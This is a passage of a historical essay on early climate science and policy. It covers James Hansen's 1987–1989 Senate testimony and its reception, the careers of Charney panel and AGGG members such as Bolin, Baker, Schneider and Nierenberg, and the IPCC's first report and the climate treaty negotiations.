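Curtis Moore, a Republican aide, suggested the format of the 1986 hearing. He told Pomerance that warming was not a political problem, because political problems had solutions. The ozone hole had a solution, a treaty that governments were already negotiating, so Moore proposed discussing the two issues together. Pomerance helped persuade Senator Chafee. The NASA scientist Robert Watson showed an animation of the ozone hole growing over Antarctica. The room was full on the second day, which was devoted to warming.

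*Swifter Warming of Globe Foreseen* (Shabecoff, 1986) reported that scientists and senators agreed the danger had become an "imminent reality". Some of the attention came from confusion, as when Peter Jennings of ABC News warned viewers that the ozone hole could cause floods and drought. The witnesses also overstated the speed of warming, as the Concord Monitor's *30 years ago senate hearings warned climate change* (2016) points out.

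By the autumn of 1987, political and public interest in global warming seemed to be growing. Governments had just agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy ozone, and warming had been on the cover of *Time* in October. Pomerance and Gordon MacDonald persuaded Senator Johnston of Louisiana, a major oil-producing state, to hold a hearing on 9 November.

Hansen sent his statement to the White House budget office for approval, as government witnesses had to. On the Friday before the hearing, he learned that the office wanted changes. He refused and appeared as a private citizen, listed as "Atmospheric Scientist, New York, N.Y." He had prepared an explanation in case a senator asked why, but none did. Wirth, a new senator from Colorado, later told Time magazine that six or seven people had come to watch and "two or three of them were lost tourists".

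### What Hansen said on 23 June 1988

Hansen gave the committee three conclusions, recorded in the transcript of his statement (Hansen (1988), *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*):

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since people began measuring temperature with instruments.
2. The warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
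3. In his group's computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already strong enough to start changing the odds of extreme weather, such as summer heat waves.

The 99 percent figure comes from a step between the first conclusion and the second. Global temperature varies from year to year even without a lasting cause. *1988*, a draft chapter of Hansen's memoirs (Hansen, 2021), gives the typical size of this variation, the standard deviation, as 0.13°C. By 1988 the planet was about 0.4°C, or three standard deviations, warmer than its 1951–1980 average. If temperatures follow a bell curve, a departure that large happens by chance well under 1 percent of the time. Hansen therefore said with 99 percent confidence that this was "a real warming trend". He did not put a number on the probability that greenhouse gases had caused it.

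Thirty years of data may not capture natural changes that take many decades, which weakens the calculation. If the climate can drift by several tenths of a degree over a century without an outside cause, a departure of 0.4°C is less surprising than the calculation suggests.

Hansen argued separately that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. It was about as large as his model predicted from the known rise in these gases. The upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, and the land seemed to be warming more than the open ocean, both of which are expected from greenhouse gases. He told the senators that this pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge" and that other factors were also affecting the climate. But he considered the case very strong and said that the greenhouse effect "is changing our climate now".

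Most people missed the distinction. The next day, Philip Shabecoff wrote in the *New York Times* that Hansen was 99 percent certain that the warming was not natural but came from CO2 and other gases. Hansen still calls that article an accurate account of what he meant to say, which suggests he did not much mind the stronger claim.

Hansen modeled three possible futures. In scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions kept growing as before. In scenario C, drastic cuts stopped the gases from accumulating further by 2000. Scenario B fell between the two. He also used the model to estimate how often cities would have hot summers, which he defined as summers like the hottest ten of the thirty between 1951 and 1980, when the chance of one was therefore one in three. For Washington, he estimated a chance of 40–60 percent in the late 1980s and 55–70 percent in the 1990s, a change he thought ordinary people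 would notice.

He also told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". However, his model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and the Southeast, and he suggested this was because the Atlantic warmed more slowly than the land, which could change air circulation. He got this explanation from a colleague during a coffee break that morning, and it later caused him trouble.

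The other witnesses that day were Syukuro Manabe, Michael Oppenheimer, George Woodwell, Daniel Dudek and William Moomaw. Manabe, who was a decade older than Hansen and, by Hansen's account, a more accomplished scientist, put Hansen's charts on the projector.

### Wirth's staff, Pomerance and the open windows

After the 1987 hearing, Wirth asked his aide David Harwood to consult experts and draft a large package of energy and climate legislation. Harwood consulted Pomerance first. Hansen had told Pomerance that nobody would pay attention to hearings on global warming in cool weather.

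Harwood later told Grist that they had agreed to "figure out when it'd be really hot in Washington". *Time* reported in January 1989 that Wirth had scheduled the new hearing for the summer, hoping the heat would make people pay attention. The office told reporters to expect a major statement, and Hansen called Pomerance the day before to make sure of good coverage. Half an hour before the hearing, Wirth asked Hansen to speak first. It was about 100°F (38°C) outside, and fifteen television cameras were in the room.

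In 2007 Wirth added to this story, telling the PBS programme *Frontline* that his staff had opened all the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work. Journalists and John Kerry repeated the claim. When the *Washington Post* investigated in 2015, people involved, including Hansen, said it was not true, according to Fox News' *Kerry accused of exaggerating role as senator in early global warming hearings*. Wirth withdrew the claim.

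The *Post* also concluded that the committee had chosen the date to fit the timetable for a bill, and that the heat was a coincidence. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a history of climate denial, lists the evidence on both points and sides with Wirth's original version, arguing that politics had made it embarrassing by 2015. The notes seem wrong about the windows, because Wirth has retracted that story and the television lights were enough to heat the room. They are more convincing about the season. Stephen Schneider, like *Time*, wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked the date for its heat, long before anyone had a reason to deny it. Perhaps Wirth's staff wanted a summer hearing and the bill determined the day. They could not have known months ahead that 23 June would set a record or fall during a drought.

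Pomerance wanted to turn the publicity into a specific demand before the Toronto conference opened four days later. He met Harwood and two energy and budget analysts and proposed cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000. One of the analysts thought this was roughly what better energy efficiency could achieve, and Pomerance added that "20 by 2000" sounded good. Wirth called for the cut in his Toronto speech, and the conference adopted it with a deadline of 2005. If Rich's account is complete, a lobbyist proposed one of the first international emissions targets as a round number, and experts found it plausible.

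### Was it the drought or the claim?

The simplest explanation for why Hansen got more attention in 1988 than in 1987 is the weather. He testified on a rainy day in November 1987, and almost nobody noticed. When he testified again in June 1988, crops were dying across the Midwest and barges were stuck on the Mississippi, and he appeared on the front page.

Hansen's recollections and the press coverage both support this. Hansen told Weart that his message had not changed much between the two hearings. When he looked back at his 1987 material, he found early versions of the figures for his 1988 paper, and even the maps he showed the senators in June. In a 1993 study, Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee found that the room was full of reporters who expected a story related to the drought. The Associated Press (1988) began its report by saying that warming had arrived but was not to blame for the drought.

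But several other things had changed since November:

- In 1987 Hansen had mainly made forecasts. In 1988 he said that warming had already been detected, which was a much better headline.
- He had new data, because the first five months of 1988 were the warmest on record.
- The *Journal of Geophysical Research* had accepted his paper on the model results.
- The budget office approved his testimony with minimal edits, so he could speak as a NASA director. Hansen thinks officials were distracted by the presidential election.
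- Wirth's staff had told the press to come.

Five other witnesses testified on the same hot day, during the same drought, and none of them became famous for it, though Manabe was at least as distinguished as Hansen. The drought therefore cannot explain why reporters concentrated on Hansen in particular. His willingness to say that warming had begun probably does, although he also spoke first and Wirth's office had advertised him.

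The 1986 hearing filled the room and made the front pages without a drought or an announcement that the greenhouse effect had been detected, but it did involve the ozone hole. This suggests that journalists needed a visible event to connect with the warning, but that it did not have to be a drought. Like the 1988 hearing, the 1986 one was held in June, and three hearings are too few to rule out the season as an explanation.

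The drought probably explains most of why Hansen had a larger audience in 1988 than in 1987. What he could tell that audience depended on his research. He could not have announced a record in June without the temperature series he had been building since the 1970s, or compared it with a prediction without the model. Without the drought, he would probably have received more coverage than in 1987, because his claim was stronger, but much less than he did.

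Before the hearing, 42 senators had already asked President Reagan in March to seek a climate treaty, and in May he and Mikhail Gorbachev had promised to cooperate on warming. *Witnessing Climate Change* (Rosenblum, Lifton and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless calls the hearing the turning point, and *Of loaded dice and heated arguments* (O'Donnell, 2000) says that the public debate "all started" that day. The hearing had a clearer effect on the public. In surveys over the following months, 68 percent of Americans said they had heard of the greenhouse effect, compared with 38 percent in 1981. Some of that increase must have come from seven years of other news and from the drought.

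### What colleagues objected to

Hansen heard the main objection to his testimony at NASA headquarters on the morning of the hearing, before he testified. Ichtiaque Rasool, the scientist who had got him his job, was presenting a programme to detect climate change and remarked that no respectable scientist would say the signal had already appeared. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to. Rasool had also attacked the 1981 paper, accusing Hansen's group of trying to get more funding.

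Many climatologists shared Rasool's doubts. *Time* reported that they considered the statement premature and feared that the public would lose interest after one cool summer. Schneider, who wanted action on emissions, also hesitated to say that human-caused warming had already appeared. Most of these scientists expected the planet to warm, but they disagreed about whether anyone could yet distinguish the warming from natural variation, and about what would happen to their credibility if Hansen was wrong.

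Hansen had already answered them in the corridor after the hearing. He told reporters that it was "time to stop waffling so much" and say that the evidence was pretty strong. He had written the line down in advance for the press but had forgotten to use it in the hearing.

Jerome Namias, a highly respected weather forecaster, was angry. He insisted that the drought had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect, and he had seen Hansen imply otherwise on television. Broecker called Hansen from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a written clarification he could read out. Hansen refused, although he suspected that the Academy was considering him for membership. He didn't accept that there was no connection at all, and he worried that newspapers would use any admission of error to discredit the rest of his testimony. Hansen now thinks Namias was partly right, because Hansen's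 model was too crude to support the remark about the Atlantic.

Most news reports said Hansen had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, which he had explicitly declined to do. A climatologist who testified to a House subcommittee in May 1989 defended him on this point and blamed the publicity, in remarks published by the National Academies Press.

Hansen tried to correct the impression on a Sunday television programme three days after the hearing. He brought two large dice. The first represented the climate of 1951–1980, with two red sides for hot summers, two blue for cool ones and two white for average ones. The second represented the end of the century and had four red sides. Nobody can say that the extra red sides caused a particular red throw, but anyone who keeps throwing the second die will notice that red comes up more often.

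Accounts differ on how much he did after that. Rich describes a one-man publicity campaign, with news conferences and quotations in nearly every article. Hansen remembers avoiding most interviews and passing requests to Oppenheimer and Schneider, who were better at them. His wife had just told him that she had breast cancer, which makes his version easier to believe for the first few weeks. He testified again in May 1989 and brought a paper answering some of the criticisms. The White House budget office altered his statement for that hearing. The following month, an article titled "James Hansen versus the World" summarised scientists' views. All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022) considers the article a fair account of the consensus but its title misleading.

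### How the projections turned out

Scientists have since compared Hansen's 1988 projections with what happened, checking both his guesses about future emissions and his calculations of how the climate would respond to them.

Of the three scenarios, B came closest to the actual heating effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences, but Skeptical Science calculates that it was about 16 percent too high. One reason is that the Montreal Protocol cut emissions of CFCs, which are greenhouse gases. During the first ten years, the real figures were very close to scenario C, even though nobody had made the drastic CO2 cuts it assumed. The model was also fairly sensitive, warming by 4.2°C for doubled CO2, near the top of the range Charney's panel had given in 1979.

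RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) compares Hansen's projections with a simple alternative. A forecaster in the 1980s who knew nothing about greenhouse gases might have predicted that temperatures would stay at their average for the previous twenty years. All three of Hansen's scenarios did better. This is a low standard for a warming planet, but whether the projections would meet it was in dispute in 1988. An earlier RealClimate check notes that Hansen's group ran each scenario only once. Researchers now run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions and average the results, which removes much of the random weather.

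The IPCC did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on climate. Hansen was right seven years earlier, but his critics were not necessarily unreasonable, because they had asked whether the evidence available in 1988 was enough to support his conclusion. His 99 percent confidence that the warming was more than year-to-year noise was defensible. His statement about the cause depended more on his confidence in his own model, and other scientists had less reason to share that confidence.

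## What happened to the other early researchers?

Most people remember Bert Bolin and James Hansen from this history, but their careers are a poor guide to what usually happened. Studying only famous scientists can make it seem that early climate work usually led to influence, because it leaves out the researchers who never gained any. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. One way to reduce it is to choose a list of people for reasons unrelated to their later careers, then find out what each of them went on to do.

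### Two rosters

The Charney panel, whose nine members estimated the warming from doubled CO2 in July 1979, is a good group for tracing what happened to early climate researchers. It predates almost every senior policy post in climate, and its membership probably depended partly on who was free that summer. Nierenberg and colleagues say that Robert White, who chaired the Academy's National Research Council, contacted Charney directly because the question seemed urgent. Charney fitted the study in at the end of a summer meeting of the Climate Research Board.

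A senior policy role here means heading a national agency or an official body that advises governments on climate, at some point after joining the list.

| Charney panel member | Specialty | Later senior policy role |
|---|---|---|
| Jule Charney, MIT | Atmospheric dynamics, weather forecasting | None; died in 1981 |
| Akio Arakawa, UCLA | Atmospheric modelling | None |
| D. James Baker, University of Washington | Physical oceanography | Head of NOAA, 1993–2001 |
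| Bert Bolin, Stockholm University | Meteorology, carbon cycle | Chairman of the IPCC, 1988–97 |
| Robert Dickinson, NCAR | Atmospheric modelling | None |
| Richard Goody, Harvard | Radiation in planetary atmospheres | None |
| Cecil Leith, NCAR | Atmospheric modelling, turbulence | None |
| Henry Stommel, Woods Hole | Ocean circulation | None |
| Carl Wunsch, MIT | Ocean circulation | None |

Two of the nine reached a senior policy role. The other seven were eminent scientists, and several helped plan large research programmes, but none went on to run an agency or chair an official climate body.

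A second roster comes from Agrawala, who names the six members of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG).

| AGGG member | Specialty | Later senior policy role |
|---|---|---|
| Bert Bolin, Sweden | Meteorology, carbon cycle | Chairman of the IPCC, 1988–97 |
| Georgy Golitsyn, Soviet Union | Atmospheric physics | None; directed a research institute in Moscow |
| Gordon Goodman, Sweden | Ecology, energy policy | None; directed the Stockholm Environment Institute |
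| Kenneth Hare, Canada | Climatology | None in climate; led a review of nuclear safety for Ontario |
| Mohamed Kassas, Egypt | Desert ecology | None; had earlier been president of a world conservation union |
| Syukuro Manabe, United States | Climate modelling | None |

Only Bolin qualifies, so the share is one in six. The two lists together contain 14 people, including Bolin, who is on both. Two of the 14 reached a senior role.

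These figures are weak evidence. Even if the Charney panel were a random sample of a larger field, a standard calculation would put the true share anywhere between about 3 and 60 percent. But Charney chose people with high reputations, and a list of ordinary researchers would probably have included fewer future agency heads. The AGGG is even less useful for estimating how likely a scientist was to get a policy role, because a seat on it was already a policy role.

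The count also depends on the definition. Hansen, who supplied results to Charney's panel but was not a member, would count as "none". He ran a research laboratory and never held a senior policy post, yet few people would say he had less influence on climate politics than Baker. Goodman also counts as "none", although he wrote the climate material in the Brundtland Report. A count of offices misses people like these. The individual cases below are not a representative sample, but they show some of the ways a scientist could become involved.

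### Michael Oppenheimer and George Woodwell

Michael Oppenheimer came to climate policy from astrophysics. His CV (Oppenheimer, 2024) lists a chemistry degree from MIT in 1966 and a doctorate in chemical physics from Chicago in 1970. According to the Heinz Awards' *Michael Oppenheimer*, he then spent ten years at what became the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, followed by 21 as chief scientist of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group. That puts his move in about 1981.

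In *Oral history interview with Michael Oppenheimer* (2021), Oppenheimer explains that he moved from the chemistry of comets into environmental policy because acid rain was acidifying lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains. He had already been politically active as a student in the 1960s. At the Environmental Defense Fund, he worked on whether cutting sulphur emissions by some proportion would cut acid rain by the same proportion. The answer mattered to power companies, and he later saw its relevance to carbon emissions.

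By the mid-1980s Michael Oppenheimer was head of the Environmental Defense Fund's atmosphere programme and worried about warming, but he admits he was not sure how to interest governments in it. The 1985 Villach meeting gave him a basis for doing so, and within two years he was helping to organise the workshops at Villach and Bellagio. He contributed mainly his experience of another pollution problem. He only just counts as an early climate scientist by the definition used in this history.

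After 21 years of advocacy at the Fund, he returned to academia in 2002 as a professor at Princeton. He also worked on IPCC reports and became co-editor of *Climatic Change*, one of the main journals in the field. He had kept publishing research while he was at the Fund, which presumably made the return much easier.

George Woodwell helped found several advocacy groups while he was still a researcher. As an ecologist at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island in the 1960s, he measured how the pesticide DDT accumulated in a local marsh. The campaign against DDT there led him and others to set up the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967. Nierenberg and colleagues also list him as a founder of the Natural Resources Defense Council and the World Resources Institute. So when forests and CO2 became his main subject in the 1970s, he already knew lawyers, donors and officials.

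In July 1979 Woodwell, MacDonald, Revelle and Keeling sent the White House's Council on Environmental Quality a short report urging that energy policy take account of CO2. Ruth Clusen, an assistant secretary, had suggested that synthetic fuels would add only about 1 percent to the world's CO2 emissions in 1990, and that this was insignificant. Woodwell wrote to her that October, saying he saw little basis for allowing "any further aggravation of that problem". The government went ahead with synthetic fuels anyway. In 1985 Woodwell founded his own research centre at Woods Hole, and in 1988 he testified alongside Hansen.

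It is hard to say whether advocacy harmed Woodwell's reputation. In 1978 he and several colleagues estimated that clearing forests might release as much CO2 as burning fossil fuels. Geochemists objected strongly because they could not see where so much carbon would have gone, and later estimates were much lower. But they would have objected to that number no matter who published it.

### Stephen Schneider and the public

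Stephen Schneider decided early that he wanted to talk to the public. He trained in engineering and plasma physics at Columbia. In 1971, at the Goddard Institute, he and Ichtiaque Rasool, who later criticized Hansen, published a paper in *Science* warning that a large increase in dust and smoke could cool the planet by several degrees. Schneider soon found that the paper had underestimated the effect of CO2 and said so in print, but critics of climate policy kept quoting the paper against him for the rest of his life.

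Stephen Schneider moved to NCAR in Colorado and founded *Climatic Change* in the mid-1970s. In 1976 he published a popular book, *The Genesis Strategy*, which argued that governments should store food against bad harvests, as Joseph advised Pharaoh to do. In 1977 he appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*, which had a far larger audience than any congressional hearing on climate. After that, journalists and congressional staff had an obvious person to call. Schneider is probably the clearest case among these researchers of someone who planned his public role, though he still needed the food crisis of the 1970s to create demand for the book.

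Scientists who moved into policy drew criticism. The climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought that scientists should settle their uncertainties among themselves before alarming anyone, and he criticised Schneider for doing the opposite. In 1989 Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who want public attention are tempted to offer frightening scenarios and leave out their doubts, and that each has to balance being effective with being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents regularly left out that sentence when they quoted the passage as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose.

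He never held a senior government post. He advised officials from several administrations, wrote for the IPCC and moved to Stanford in 1992.

### Roger Revelle's student

Roger Revelle set out to interest Washington in CO2 in the 1950s, but his later influence on Al Gore came about by accident.

In 1964 Revelle left California for Harvard, where he directed a centre for population studies. In the late 1960s he taught an undergraduate course there and showed the class Keeling's first years of CO2 measurements. Gore, a senator's son, was one of the students. He apparently did not expect to go into politics at that point, but he entered Congress in 1977.

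When he was about twenty, Gore spent a term studying CO2 under Revelle, whom he admired. Most politicians who heard about the subject spent only an afternoon on it. Gore has often described Revelle's course as the start of his interest in the climate, which lasted for decades. Revelle was a witness at Gore's 1981 hearings on CO2, and Gore became a senator in 1985 and vice president in 1993.

Revelle's influence on Gore is easy to overstate. The story comes from Gore himself, and people like to trace their careers to a good teacher. A politician with his interest in science might well have found the subject by 1981 without Revelle, since scientists were by then briefing any interested member of Congress. Revelle also taught hundreds of students, and nobody writes about how his lectures affected the others.

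Revelle could not control how people used his name, either. In April 1991, three months before he died, a small magazine published an article by the physicist S. Fred Singer, Revelle and the engineer Chauncey Starr, which argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. During the 1992 election, Gore's opponents used it to claim that his own teacher disagreed with him. Revelle's former assistant Justin Lancaster said that Revelle had been ill and had contributed little to the article. Singer denied this and sued Lancaster. They settled the case, but people who knew Revelle continued to disagree about what he had believed.

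### D. James Baker and Michael MacCracken

Baker was the only Charney panel member besides Bolin to reach a senior role, and he did so fourteen years after the panel met. He had been a dean at the University of Washington and president of a consortium of oceanographic institutions, according to *Dr. D. James Baker*, a short biography. He wanted to run NOAA. In NOAA (2001), the agency's staff newsletter, he recalled that he had interviewed for the job in the 1980s, then "stayed close to NOAA issues" and worked with Senator Gore on satellites and the release of classified data.

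When Gore became vice president, Baker told him that he would like the job. In early 1993 Baker withdrew from a talk to Washington meteorologists, telling them he was on his way to be interviewed. Clinton announced the choice on 12 February (*Nomination for Under Secretary and Assistant Secretaries of Commerce*, 1993), and the Senate confirmed Baker in May.

Climate seems to have had little to do with Baker's appointment. Clinton praised Baker and his deputy for their scientific skills, their experience of managing laboratories and their commitment to the environment, and did not mention warming. When Baker left in January 2001, the achievements he was proudest of were also mostly in other areas: recovering fish stocks, new ships, and a budget that had grown from about $1.8 billion to over $3 billion. He did predict that the effects of warming would be unmistakable within ten years. His week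 on the Charney panel may have strengthened his reputation, but he would probably have got the job without it. If so, only Bolin's career supports the idea that early work on CO2 led to high office.

Michael MacCracken worked on climate for much longer before he moved into a policy role. He joined the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a California weapons laboratory, in 1968 and spent 25 years there simulating climate and air pollution on computers. He became head of his division in 1987. Franz names him as one of four scientists whose reports formed the introduction to the 1983 Villach report on ecosystems and society.

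Michael MacCracken's laboratory sent him to Washington on temporary assignment in 1993, as he explains in *Statement by Dr. Michael C. MacCracken* (2007), his testimony to a House subcommittee. A 1990 act of Congress required federal agencies to coordinate their research on global change, and by 1993 they needed an office to do it. MacCracken became the office's first executive director, and his assignment in Washington lasted until 2002.

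The programme he helped coordinate had a combined budget of nearly $2 billion a year, but he controlled almost none of it. His main achievement was the first national assessment of what climate change would mean for the United States, which ran from 1997 to 2001. The act required an assessment but Congress provided no money for one, so the organisers divided the work into about 30 pieces and asked eight agencies to pay for them. They found money for about 25. Twenty teams held regional workshops, and twelve eventually published reports.

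MacCracken thought his experience at Livermore had prepared him for this, because he had led joint projects among laboratories and universities there without controlling their funds either. That seems right, since fewer people could have persuaded eight agencies to share the cost than could have explained the greenhouse effect to them. After 2002 he volunteered for the Climate Institute, a small organisation in Washington. Its board chairman in 2007 was William Nitze, the former State Department official who had written to Oppenheimer about the IPCC's origins.

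### Syukuro Manabe and Charles David Keeling

Manabe and Keeling did research that the whole field depended on, and both remained researchers for nearly all their careers. Manabe moved from Tokyo to the US Weather Bureau in 1958 because the head of its new modelling group invited him, and he stayed with that group for almost forty years. He led a research programme on global warming in Japan from 1997 to 2001, then returned to Princeton.

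Others invited Syukuro Manabe into each of his policy roles. One of the sponsors of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases nominated him to the group, and a Senate committee asked him to testify in 1988. After he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2021, he said that curiosity had driven his work and that he had not imagined how much it would matter.

Heymann and colleagues suggest that Manabe stayed in the background partly because he used climate models heuristically, to understand how the atmosphere works, while Schneider, Hansen and Bolin used them to predict what it would do. A senator can act on a prediction, but an account of how water vapour amplifies warming mostly interests other scientists. However, the historians drew this distinction in 2018, when everyone knew who had become prominent, and Manabe's models did make predictions. Differences in temperament may explain as much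 as differences in how these scientists used models.

Keeling was a little more involved in policy than people tend to assume. He attended the 1963 meeting of the Conservation Foundation, sat on the subpanel that reported on CO2 to President Johnson's science advisers in 1965, and signed Woodwell's report in 1979. This work did not lead to a policy career, and he does not seem to have wanted one. He worked at Scripps from 1956 until his death in 2005.

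Keeling's contacts with officials were mostly about money. The measurements on Mauna Loa stopped for several weeks in 1964 because he ran out of funds, and he later had to persuade agencies that the measurements were worth continuing even though they looked routine. Someone else could have given the testimony he would have given in Washington, but the record might have suffered if he had left in 1965. People who went into policy, including Revelle and Gore, used his graph for decades.

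### Robert Watson and the ozone assessments

Robert Watson, a British chemist, had measured how fast gases react with one another. Scientists needed these measurements to work out whether CFCs destroyed ozone. By the early 1980s he was managing NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, and from that position he organised the international assessments of the ozone layer.

Oppenheimer credits Watson with helping to develop the assessment process and says the IPCC copied part of it. In 1993, the year Baker and MacCracken took up their posts, Watson joined the White House science office. He moved to the World Bank in 1996 and succeeded Bolin as IPCC chairman in 1997.

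Watson had not been one of the early CO2 researchers, but he reached the most senior scientific post in climate policy, which none of the American members of Charney's panel did. Governments probably cared more that he had already run assessments they could accept than about which gas he had studied. He only partly planned his move into policy. He sought out the work of organising assessments, but the ozone treaty made other people want him to do it again.

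Robert Watson lost the chairmanship of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2002. The previous year, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked the new Bush administration in a memo whether Watson could be replaced. The administration then supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and the member governments elected him. Many developing countries wanted a chairman from the developing world, so the memo may not have decided the outcome. Scientists continued to think highly of Watson.

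### William Nierenberg and the Marshall Institute

Some senior scientists used the same kind of standing to oppose regulation. William Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, became director of Scripps in 1965 and belonged to the JASONs when they began studying CO2 in 1977. Specialists were unimpressed by what Nierenberg and colleagues call the group's "little physics project", because its model was even simpler than the specialists' own models. William Nierenberg was nevertheless one of the better-informed outsiders by the time he agreed to chair the Academy's 1983 committee.

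In 1984 William Nierenberg, Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which most physicists who spoke publicly about it thought would fail. Climate was not their concern at the time. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Jastrow had founded the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, where James Hansen had worked for him.

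As the Cold War ended, they turned to global warming. In 1989 the institute published a report arguing that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming since the 1880s, and that a weaker sun might offset the greenhouse effect in the next century. Officials in George H. W. Bush's White House invited the researchers to brief them. John Sununu, the chief of staff, who had a doctorate in engineering and distrusted climate models, found the report persuasive.

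Nierenberg mostly planned his move into policy, and old contacts helped him. Officials had been taking advice on weapons from him and his colleagues for thirty years, so the group did not need a hot summer or a hearing to reach them. Few specialists agreed with the group's argument about the sun, and most specialists had far less access to officials.

In an essay in the collection by Rosenblum and colleagues, Naomi Oreskes uses a group of prominent physicists as a warning about experts who ignore the limits of their expertise. They had sided with the tobacco industry against public health specialists before they turned to other subjects. Nierenberg is a main figure in the book she wrote about them with Erik Conway, but this charge fits him less well than it fits Seitz, who had run a research programme for a tobacco company. Nierenberg knew the subject of CO2, having chaired a committee on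 it for three years, and still came to a conclusion that most of his former committee would have rejected.

### What did speaking out cost?

Most of the evidence on reputation concerns what scientists feared. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and the philosopher Dale Jamieson asked scientists who worked on environmental assessments about speaking in public. Many said they would lose credibility, and Oreskes concluded that they meant credibility with other scientists in their field, not with the public or politicians. Several pointed to Hansen as a warning. Oreskes remembers colleagues around 1990 who thought he had gone "out on a limb".

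Her explanation is that doctors and lawyers have clients, licences and written codes of conduct, while scientists mostly have one another's approval. She adds that before the Second World War, many earth scientists had to explain themselves to the public to raise money. Afterwards, much of their funding came from federal agencies, often through officials who were also scientists, and earth scientists lost the habit of explaining themselves to the public.

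She also thinks the fear was exaggerated, since Hansen went on to win many prizes. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1996, despite his argument with some of its members in 1988, and it elected Schneider in 2002. But one would expect Hansen and Schneider to survive the criticism, because they had strong publication records and events later supported most of what they had said. No history of climate policy would include a young researcher who spoke out in 1980 and then failed to get a permanent job, or one who stayed silent after watching what happened to Hansen.

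## What did their influence achieve, and where did it stop?

By 1990 a few of the early climate scientists had better access to governments than Revelle could have hoped for in the 1950s. Bolin chaired a panel whose members were states, and senators kept inviting Hansen to testify. The 1992 treaty is the government decision that this access most likely changed, because the man who chaired the negotiations later explained how the scientists' work had helped. It is much harder to tell whether the scientists also reduced emissions.

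### The first report

The IPCC's officers first met in February 1989, and governments adopted the panel's first report eighteen months later. At that first meeting, John Houghton's working group on science proposed a "policy document" of about 20 pages to summarise its results. The officers agreed and asked the groups on impacts and policy responses to write one too. These became the summaries for policymakers, probably the only part of an IPCC report that most officials read.

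According to Agrawala, the panel had little money and no formal rules for checking its work. The science group organised a review like a journal's peer review, but with many more reviewers. This was fairly easy because its field was mature and people knew who the experts were. Some Western scientists worried about how the Soviets were managing the impacts group, so the officers pressed it to consult more widely. The officers did not require peer review from the policy group, which was mostly lawyers and negotiators. Governments reviewed and approved all three groups' summaries.

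The science summary had by far the most effect. It projected that, without new policies, the world would warm faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years, and by most accounts this projection did a lot to start the treaty talks. It also said that scientists were unlikely to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally for at least ten years, so on that point the IPCC sided with Hansen's critics. The other two summaries were less certain, reflected more disagreement and often had to rely on value judgements.

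Governments met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to adopt the report. A British diplomat whom Agrawala quotes remembered that the meeting nearly broke down and finished at four in the morning, a day late, with most of the delegates crowded around the podium shouting at each other.

Arguments over IPCC summaries are often about emphasis. Small island states want stronger warnings, while oil producers want more about uncertainty and about gases other than CO2. Poor countries want the text to stress that rich countries caused most past emissions, while rich countries want more attention on future emissions, most of which will come from poor countries. These points can all be true at once, so more data would not settle the arguments.

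### Bolin and the treaty talks

As chairman, Bolin kept the panel from recommending policies. He also kept it from deciding which research deserved funding, because he thought such decisions would bring in politics. He put much of his effort into getting more countries to take part. In 1988, 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended the first session, and 48 attended in 1990. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 to bring 80 experts from developing countries to its meetings.

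Tolba hoped that a small group of officials and lawyers could quietly prepare a convention, as a similar group had done for ozone. Brazil and Mexico distrusted both this group and the IPCC, and thought that climate was inseparable from economic development. They pressed the UN General Assembly to take over the talks, and the United States eventually supported them. In 1990 the Assembly created a separate negotiating committee. After that, the IPCC supplied the science and diplomats on the committee wrote the treaty.

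Bolin addressed every session of that committee. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired it, said this helped keep "the pot hot". In 1992, shortly before the Rio summit, the IPCC published an update that confirmed its main findings. Its policy group had already drawn up a first list of possible elements for a convention, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

Ripert told Agrawala in 1997 that governments would "definitely not" have negotiated and signed the convention without the IPCC. He thought the panel had mattered largely because governments belonged to it. Taking part had taught many officials about the problem, which made them more willing to negotiate.

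Agrawala trusts this judgement because Ripert was not a scientist with a stake in the panel and came from a country with limited political interest in climate. But Ripert had chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries, so he was not quite an outsider. Also, within three months of the panel's first session, long before it reported anything, the General Assembly had asked for possible elements of a convention. Some treaty might therefore have come anyway, perhaps later and with fewer members. Ripert's claim about officials is more convincing, since he spent two years negotiating with them.

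Relations between the IPCC and the negotiators were worse after Rio. In May 1994 Ripert's successor, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, complained that the IPCC had a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said it had nourished the idea of a convention but could not feed the creature now that it was walking. The IPCC had postponed a workshop from April to October, but the negotiators needed the results in August. Bolin had already proposed regular meetings between the officers of the two bodies, and the IPCC later began writing short technical papers that took about six months to produce.

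### The budget office rewrites Hansen

A government scientist can have little control over his own testimony, as Hansen found in 1989. He was due to appear before Al Gore's Senate subcommittee on 8 May and sent his statement to the White House budget office as usual, but this time the office changed the scientific content.

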